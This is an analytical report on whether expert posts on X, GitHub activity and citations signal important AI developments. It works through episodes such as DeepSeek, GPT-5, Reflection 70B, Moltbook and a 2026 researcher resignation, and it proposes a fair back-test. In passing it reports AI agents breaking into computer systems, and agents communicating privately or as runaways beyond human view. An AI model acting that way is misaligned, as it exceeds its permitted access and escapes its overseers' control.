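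*TweetPap* (Jain and Singh, 2021) covers 367,124 tweets from 2010 to 2019 about 125,521 arXiv papers. Papers with one tweet had 7.9 citations on average, and papers with five had 21.2. But among papers with at least ten retweets and 20 citations, the correlation between retweets and citations was between −0.06 and 0.24, depending on how long after the retweets the citations peaked. Leaving out unpopular papers tends to weaken a correlation, so the correlation across all papers might be stronger. Still, retweets were of little use for ranking papers that were already fairly popular.

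Automated accounts are probably part of the problem. Of the ten accounts that tweeted about the most papers, nine were bots that announce new arXiv papers. A tracked panel of practitioners might be a better guide, because it excludes the bots and the many people who post about papers but know little about the subject.

Deciding whose shares to count is also difficult. *A High-Scale Assessment of Social Media and Mainstream Media in Scientific Communication* (2025) found that scientists with more followers were more likely to tweet papers from their own field, while highly cited scientists were, if anything, less likely to. A tracker that gave extra weight to highly cited scientists might therefore count more recommendations from people sharing papers outside their specialty.

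Guandalino, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *GitScholar*, found that activity on GitHub, a site where programmers publish code and mark the projects they like, was a stronger and cleaner signal of future citations than a public snapshot of Twitter data. They trained a model on papers from 2021 to 2023, then tested how well it could pick, from 94,525 papers published between June 2024 and June 2025, the 1,000 that would have the most citations after a year. For each prediction, the model could use only what was known on that day. Adding GitHub activity raised its precision by up to 12 percentage points over a model that already had information about the authors and any early citations. GitHub activity was most useful one to two weeks after a paper appeared.

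The GitHub study is very close to the back-test that trackers of expert attention need. Someone could repeat it with a panel's shares in place of GitHub activity. They would need to compare the result with a model that uses information about authors, because a panel might pick many future successes just by sharing whatever famous people write. However, the GitHub study tests only prediction, and a paper with popular code may gain citations partly because the code made it better known.

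### What citations leave out

Citations accumulate at different speeds in different parts of AI. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) found that some papers on natural language processing gather citations far faster than average, and suggests that these may introduce standard datasets and tests. A panel that liked such papers would do well if judged by citations after one year, even if it missed ideas that took longer to catch on.

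*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) found that papers funded by big technology companies were cited more but were also more insular, so some of their extra citations may reflect close ties between industry researchers as well as the value of the work.

Researchers also cite papers to correct them. Bagchi and colleagues mention COVID-19 studies that appeared as preprints and were later retracted, some with as many as 593 citations. One way to try to avoid such problems is to count only the citations that the search engine Semantic Scholar classes as highly influential, because the citing paper seems to draw heavily on the cited one. In computer science, the estimated gain from tweeting was slightly larger for these citations, at 68% of the average compared with 58% for all citations, although Bagchi and colleagues had expected promotion to affect them less.

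Citation counts miss work that never becomes a paper, which is their most serious gap for anyone following AI. As the AI Impacts team noted about its own survey, frontier companies are publishing less at the main conferences. If a company finds a better way to train models and keeps it secret, other researchers can't cite it, however much it changes the field. Suppose a panel flags ten developments in a month, four papers and six unpublished advances that show up only in new products. If two of the papers become highly cited, the panel's precision on a citation test will be 50%, whether it was right about all six unpublished advances or none of them.

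## Whether reactions picked out the right events

To judge whether practitioners reacted to the right model launches, failed products or resignations, we can compare what people posted during individual episodes with what later became clear. Citation counts don't measure this. A reaction may be a hit, a false alarm, a miss, or right but late. Several of the best-known episodes since 2024 fall into more than one of these categories, because people noticed that something had happened but misdescribed it.

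### Two early hits

DeepSeek released its V3 model on 26 December 2024. Andrej Karpathy posted about it the same day, impressed that a laboratory had trained a model close to the frontier on such a small budget. Hardly anyone outside the field reacted. DeepSeek released R1, built on V3, on 20 January 2025. The stock market reacted a week later, 32 days after Karpathy's post, when Nvidia's shares fell by 17% in a day.

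Karpathy also interpreted the news better than many investors did. A month after specialists had noticed DeepSeek's progress, these investors panicked that good models would no longer need huge numbers of Nvidia's chips. Karpathy had written in December that frontier models would still need large clusters. By July 2025 Nvidia was worth $4 trillion, more than any company before it, which doesn't settle the technical question but suggests that the investors' fears were mistaken.

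"DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report" gives the cost of the model's final training run as about $5.6 million and states that this excludes earlier research and experiments. In January, people widely but wrongly repeated the figure as the full cost of R1.

Karpathy was early again a year later. On 26 December 2025 he posted that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer, and a month later he described going within weeks from writing most of his code himself to leaving most of it to AI agents. In early January 2026 Jaana Dogan, a principal engineer at Google, posted that Anthropic's Claude Code had produced in an hour something like what her team had built over the previous year. Investors reacted only in early February, when software companies' shares fell sharply after Anthropic released plug-ins for office work.

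METR's second trial of coding tools gives these posts some indirect support, since many developers in the trial no longer wanted to work without AI. But the people posting were unusually skilled, and AI was still writing only about 27% of production code across the industry. Dogan soon added that the agent had built a toy version and she had prompted it with the ideas her team had kept after a year of work. That makes the result much less surprising, because finding out which ideas work is a large part of such a project.

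### A launch that people underrated

Sam Altman had raised expectations for months before OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, and much of the reaction on X was disappointment. Many users disliked the new model's manner and wanted the old one back. On the first day, a fault in the software that chose between its faster and slower versions also made its answers worse. Critics such as Gary Marcus took the launch as a sign that progress was slowing.

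METR's measurements didn't support that conclusion. METR estimates the length of software task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In its January 2026 table, this was 214 minutes for GPT-5 and 121 minutes for o3, which OpenAI had released 113 days before GPT-5. At that rate, the figure would double about every four and a half months, compared with every seven months over the previous six years, according to METR's earlier estimate. The margins of error are wide, but the measurements show no sign of a slowdown. METR published its first estimate for GPT-5, about two and a quarter hours, on the day of the launch.

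Most of the disappointed users were judging GPT-5 as a chatbot, and it may have improved less in that role than on the software tasks METR tested. But they were wrong to draw conclusions about AI progress in general from one product's bad week. Some practitioners judged the model more accurately. Simon Willison, who had used GPT-5 before its release, wrote that it was no dramatic departure but had become his favourite model because it seldom made mistakes. A tracker that ranked posts by shares could easily have missed such a mild assessment.

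### Three claims that fell apart

On 5 September 2024, Matt Shumer, who ran the writing start-up HyperWrite, announced on X that his Reflection 70B was the world's best open-source model. It was a modified version of Meta's Llama 3.1. Davison recalls in *IBM experts break down LLM benchmarks and best practices* that Shumer said it "clobbers" the largest version of Llama 3.1, which is nearly six times its size. The first report by the technology site VentureBeat, *Meet the new, most powerful open source AI model in the world* (2024), hailed it as "a new king".

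Two days after the announcement, the testing firm Artificial Analysis posted its own result for MMLU, a test covering many subjects. Reflection scored no better than the older Llama 3 and well below the model it was supposed to improve on, according to VentureBeat's *New open source AI leader Reflection 70B's performance questioned, accused of fraud*. Tom's Guide's *The Reflection 70B model held huge promise for AI* (2024) reports that Shumer blamed an upload error. Artificial Analysis then tested a private version, which did better but fell short of his claims, and the firm couldn't verify which model it was testing. Shumer apologised on 10 September, but VentureBeat's *Reflection 70B model maker breaks silence amid fraud accusations* (2024) noted that he still hadn't fully explained the poor results.

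Reflection 70B was a false alarm. A tracker that counted posts might have ranked the story even higher as it collapsed, because every failed test and accusation of fraud gave people another reason to post. In early 2026, Shumer published a warning about AI called "Something Big Is Happening", which also went viral, according to Antena 3's *Gândirea apocaliptică*. That attention may have been warranted, but a count of shares doesn't reflect an author's previous mistakes.

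The second claim concerned problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom runs a website that lists them and marks each one as open or solved. In October 2025 the mathematician Mehtaab Sawhney asked GPT-5 about one of the problems marked open, and it pointed him to a paper that had already solved it. He and Mark Sellke, a mathematician working at OpenAI, then used it to find existing solutions to nine more. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* reports that Sellke accurately described the ten problems as "listed as open", but Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice-president for science, then described them as "previously unsolved". Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", because GPT-5 had found existing solutions that he hadn't known about. Weil deleted his post.

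Between January 2024 and August 2025, 111 problems on Bloom's list had already moved from open to solved, some of them because someone had found an old solution, according to Quanta Magazine (2026). GPT-5's ten equalled about two months of progress at that rate. Over the following months, AI tools helped to move about 100 problems to solved, according to a page that the mathematician Terence Tao started. Most of that help was also literature searching, though in many cases the models combined known theorems. The claim about GPT-5 was false, but the people excited by it were right that language models were becoming useful to mathematicians.

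Something similar happened with Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that people were supposed only to watch. It opened on 28 January 2026, and people soon shared screenshots of agents discussing their own consciousness and how to talk in private. Two days after the launch, Karpathy called the site one of the most incredible things he had seen recently. The security firm Wiz then found that Moltbook had left its database exposed. The site's 1.5 million registered agents belonged to only about 17,000 people, and nothing prevented a person from posting as an agent. Karpathy conceded within about a day that much of the content was spam and scams but maintained that large networks of agents deserved attention.

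Moltbook was mostly a false alarm about AI agents organising themselves. Karpathy's broader point has held up better. Antena 3, relaying a New York Times essay, counts transcripts of runaway agents communicating with one another among the most disturbing AI news of summer 2026.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation thread

Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic on the evening of 8 September 2026, San Francisco time. He had spent three years training models at Anthropic and OpenAI, and he accused both of gambling with people's lives by racing to build AI that improves itself. TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026) reports his most-repeated claim, that those developing AI "earnestly believe" it could wipe out humanity before the decade ends.

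A tracker would probably not have noticed Coxon. Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* says that he barely had an online footprint, so PageRank would have given him almost no weight. The signal would have come from people who replied to him, especially Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend). Hubinger is the colleague who put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. According to the times shown in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), he replied 83 minutes after Coxon's claim about what people building AI believe. A panel that included Hubinger could therefore have flagged the story well before most newspapers covered it.

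#### What the numbers measured

Coxon's first post had 115 million views within a day, according to Mills (2026), in *Scoop*. The blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, gives 169 million by 13 September, 28 times as many as Jan Leike's post about leaving OpenAI. Leike had been one of the leaders of OpenAI's safety research when he resigned in 2024, while Coxon had worked at Anthropic for four months. The gap can't reflect how much each man knew, and probably has more to do with the public mood after a summer in which AI agents repeatedly broke into computer systems.

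Views and reposts can also give very different impressions of the same discussion. In Zeteo's copies of the posts, Hubinger's reply had 40.2 million views and 9,280 reposts, while one by Anna Wang, also of Anthropic, had 2.01 million views and 4,010 reposts. Hubinger's had 20 times as many views as Wang's but only a little over twice as many reposts.

#### What the thread revealed

In the thread and its replies, several people inside the laboratories said under their own names that they take the possibility of extinction seriously. Samuel Marks, who leads a safety research team at Anthropic, wrote that more senior employees tend to be more concerned. Alex Turner, who left Google DeepMind in June, wrote that many researchers think they are building something that could kill everyone. Both reports are first-hand, from people in a position to know what their colleagues say.

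According to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*, the computer scientist Wendy Hall told the BBC that some of the messaging could be marketing, since Anthropic and OpenAI are preparing to sell shares to the public. Coxon's finances are evidence against a marketing motive, at least for Anthropic. He told Mills that he left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, though he still has shares in OpenAI.

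Coxon also said he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors. The thread therefore didn't expose misconduct, and he rejects the label of whistleblower. He says he only repeated in public what researchers tell one another in private.

#### How many insiders agree

The posts leave this question open. Coxon wrote about "the people building AI", Turner about "many researchers", and Wang about a common sentiment among her peers, but none of them gave a proportion. Zeteo collected nine people who were sounding the alarm, so their agreement doesn't show how common alarm is. If people who agree with Coxon are ten times as likely to say so as people who disagree, we would expect twenty supportive posts for every two critical ones even if opinion in the laboratories were evenly split.

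Even Coxon's supporters assessed the risk very differently. Marcus Williams, who monitors AI agents at OpenAI, put the risk at 70% without strong intervention, according to The Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* (2026). His colleague Jason Wolfe wrote that he didn't know how likely literal extinction was, but found the pace of development terrifying.

A petition from July 2026 is better evidence of how many people are concerned. Ghaffary reports in *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI* that more than 1,000 employees of the major AI companies signed it to ask for a way to slow AI development, which is too many to be a small group of friends. But someone could sign without fearing extinction, and the petition doesn't show how many employees saw it and declined. In AI Impacts' survey, about half of researchers gave extinction or similar disempowerment at least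 a 10% chance. The number of people surveyed is known, but the survey probably reached too few people at these companies. A confidential survey of laboratory staff could provide the missing evidence, if their employers allowed it.

#### Whether they are right

Hubinger wrote in a follow-up post that he thought the risk from present models was low. He was worried about future AI that improves itself beyond human control. Insiders know more than outsiders about what the newest models can do, but working at a laboratory today provides only limited evidence about how such future systems would behave.

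Marcus thought Coxon was exaggerating what AI was likely to do soon, but found his account of the laboratories plausible and disconcerting. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus*, which quotes Marcus, adds that insiders had no method for arriving at the percentages they gave. This is a fair criticism of the numbers' precision, but it applies equally to very low estimates, so it doesn't show that the risk is small.

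According to Business Today's *Could AI really kill us all?*, contributors to MIT Technology Review disagreed about whether AI had any realistic way to kill everyone. One argued that AI with present capabilities has no way to do so, and Hubinger might well agree. The dispute is mainly about what later systems will be able to do, and view counts cannot help resolve it.

#### Whether it was news

Much of what shocked people in September was already public. Employees had signed the petition in July. In its August risk assessment, Anthropic rated the danger as low but said it was less confident of this than before, according to International Business Times. Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026) notes that hours before Coxon's thread, Aidan Clark, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, posted that he was asking himself for the first time whether things were moving too fast. The reaction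 to Coxon was therefore a late guide to what people in the laboratories believe, since a reader who had noticed the petition could have known about the unease more than a month earlier.

The thread's consequences were new. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports that on 12 September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay calling for slower gains in capability, and that Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed its direction. President Trump said that he had no concerns about extinction and worried about losing the race to build AI. Anyone who flagged the thread as important on the first evening would have been right, judging by the policy response.

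But the thread was not the only influence, since Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had announced a bill to ban superintelligence on 3 September, five days before Coxon posted. The early sharing was not independent either. According to Hindustan Times, Coxon had consulted friends and members of the AI safety community after deciding to leave, and they quickly amplified his statements. His critics call this a coordinated plot to bring in regulation, though people may also share a friend's post without coordinating.

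The effect on public opinion is also uncertain. A POLITICO poll of 2,064 American adults, taken between 13 and 15 September, found that 63% saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI would someday destroy humanity. SmarterArticles concludes that the week had shifted opinion, after citing an October 2025 survey in which 53% thought such an outcome somewhat or very likely. The two questions are too different to support that conclusion. People can see a moderate risk of an event they consider unlikely, so the POLITICO poll might have produced a higher figure even if nobody had changed their mind.

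### How far corrections travelled

Practitioners corrected the false technical claims quickly. Artificial Analysis challenged Reflection 70B within two days, Bloom answered Weil almost at once, and the main problems with Moltbook were public within a week of its launch. Social media worked well in these cases, but that depended on experts being able to check the claims. For example, anyone could download Reflection 70B and test it. A prediction that AI will cause extinction by 2036 can't be checked this year, so it won't get the same kind of correction.

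The disappointment over GPT-5 lasted longer, although METR's estimate was available from the start. The claim that progress was slowing had not come from any one person, so no individual could retract it by apologising or deleting a post.

It is much less clear whether corrections reached the people who had seen the original claims. No published counts seem to compare the two audiences for any of these episodes, and Weil deleted one of the posts that such a comparison would need to include. Four days after the announcement of Reflection 70B, VentureBeat added a warning to the top of its first report on the model. This helped later readers, but people who had read the article on the first day would have seen the warning only if they went back to it.

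A correction can also change as others repeat it. The Decoder quoted Bloom as calling the Erdős claim a "misinterpretation", which is milder than the word he used. Olson (2025), in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, overstated the correction by writing that the model had presented answers from the internet as its own. Bloom said it had found references, which is useful if the person asking knows that is what they are getting.

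Press reports distorted Hubinger's estimate even more. He had written that the risk was greater than 10% within the next decade, with no conditions attached. Scripps News' *'Gambling with our lives'* reported that he put it under 10%. The Free Press Journal got the number right but added that it applied only without stronger regulation or a coordinated slowdown. Some outlets, including TheWrap and Scripps News, did report his follow-up about the low risk from present models.

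### Why these cases give no error rate

The episodes above are a poor basis for estimating how often reactions were right, because people remember them for being dramatic. A tracked panel that flags 50 developments a quarter would have flagged 400 in two years, and these episodes would be less than 2% of them.

People also remember some outcomes better than others. Suppose 360 of the 400 flags were sound and 40 were false alarms. If people later recall 80% of the false alarms, because they were embarrassing, but only 20% of the sound flags, they will remember 32 false alarms and 72 sound flags. The panel will seem to have been wrong 31% of the time, when the true figure is 10%. A fan who collected the panel's successes would instead underestimate how often it was wrong.

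Misses are especially hard to find by looking through old posts for memorable episodes, because an important development that nobody posted about won't appear there. GPT-5 comes closest to a miss here, but people posted about it constantly and only misjudged it.

The same problem arises with individuals. Karpathy was early about DeepSeek and coding agents and too excited about Moltbook, but these three cases don't show how often he is right. He posts about many things, and this report includes these three because they became famous.

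### A fair back-test

In a fair test, the organisers would first fix the members of the panel, the rule for ranking stories and the number of stories to flag, say 50 each quarter, and would not change them later. They would then compare the panel's selection with the 50 developments that a fixed list of newspapers covered most, and with 50 chosen by a specialist editor who recorded the date of each choice. There is little reason to pay for data from a panel of 1,000 people if it can't do better than one well-read editor.

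The organisers also need a list of candidate developments that doesn't depend on any of the three methods. Before the quarter begins, they could name its sources, such as conference papers, models released for download, company announcements, new laws, reported incidents and staff departures. A clerk who doesn't see the panel's posts would enter each development with a date and a neutral description. The list would still leave out secret advances, so the test could measure recall only among developments that became public.

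An organiser who wrote the list's entries a year later could make the panel look right or wrong through the choice of wording. For example, the claim "GPT-5 solved ten open problems" was false, but GPT-5 did find forgotten solutions to ten problems, which was arguably important. The list should therefore record each claim as people first made it and add what later became known. Raters could then judge separately whether the claim was true and whether the development behind it mattered.

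A year later, at least two raters would judge each development by written criteria, without knowing who had flagged it or how widely people had shared it. Raters who had seen the Coxon thread would still remember it, but they could mark the items they remembered from social media, and the organisers could report the results with and without those items. The criteria should include an outcome that posts can hardly influence, such as a gain in measured capability, and the organisers should report it separately from policy response.

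Rating every candidate would be slow, but rating too few makes recall very uncertain. In the earlier hypothetical quarter, the panel flagged 50 of 1,000 developments, including 12 of the 20 important ones. Suppose the raters judge all 50 and a random fifth of the other 950. Each important development they find in that fifth then counts as five in the recall estimate.

| Important items found in the sample | Estimated number missed | Estimated recall |
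|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 5 | 71% |
| 2 | 10 | 55% |
| 3 | 15 | 44% |

The true recall is 60%, but chance could easily produce any of these estimates. The raters could estimate recall more precisely by also judging everything that the newspapers or the editor flagged and sampling only from the rest, because important developments are more likely to be among the flagged items.

Measuring precision takes less work, because the raters judge only the flagged items, but one quarter is still too short. Over a year, each method would flag 200 developments. If 24% of the panel's choices and 16% of the editor's turned out to matter, and the two lists didn't overlap, the difference of eight percentage points would have a margin of error of about the same size. The organisers should plan for at least two years unless they expect a larger difference.

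To compare lead times, the organisers need a common reference date, such as the first report in any of the chosen newspapers. They should use only developments that both methods caught. Otherwise a method that mostly caught slow-moving stories, such as new laws, could look quicker than one that also caught sudden ones.

Researchers should save posts as they appear, even if they plan to analyse them much later. A researcher who collected the Erdős posts today would find Sellke's accurate statement and Bloom's correction but not Weil's deleted claim, so the panel would seem more careful than it was.

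Journalists and editors also read X, so they may be taking some of their choices from the panel they are being compared with. The organisers could find out how much by recruiting two editors of similar experience and asking one to stay off social media during the test. If both chose equally well and equally early, the editor who used X would have gained little from it.
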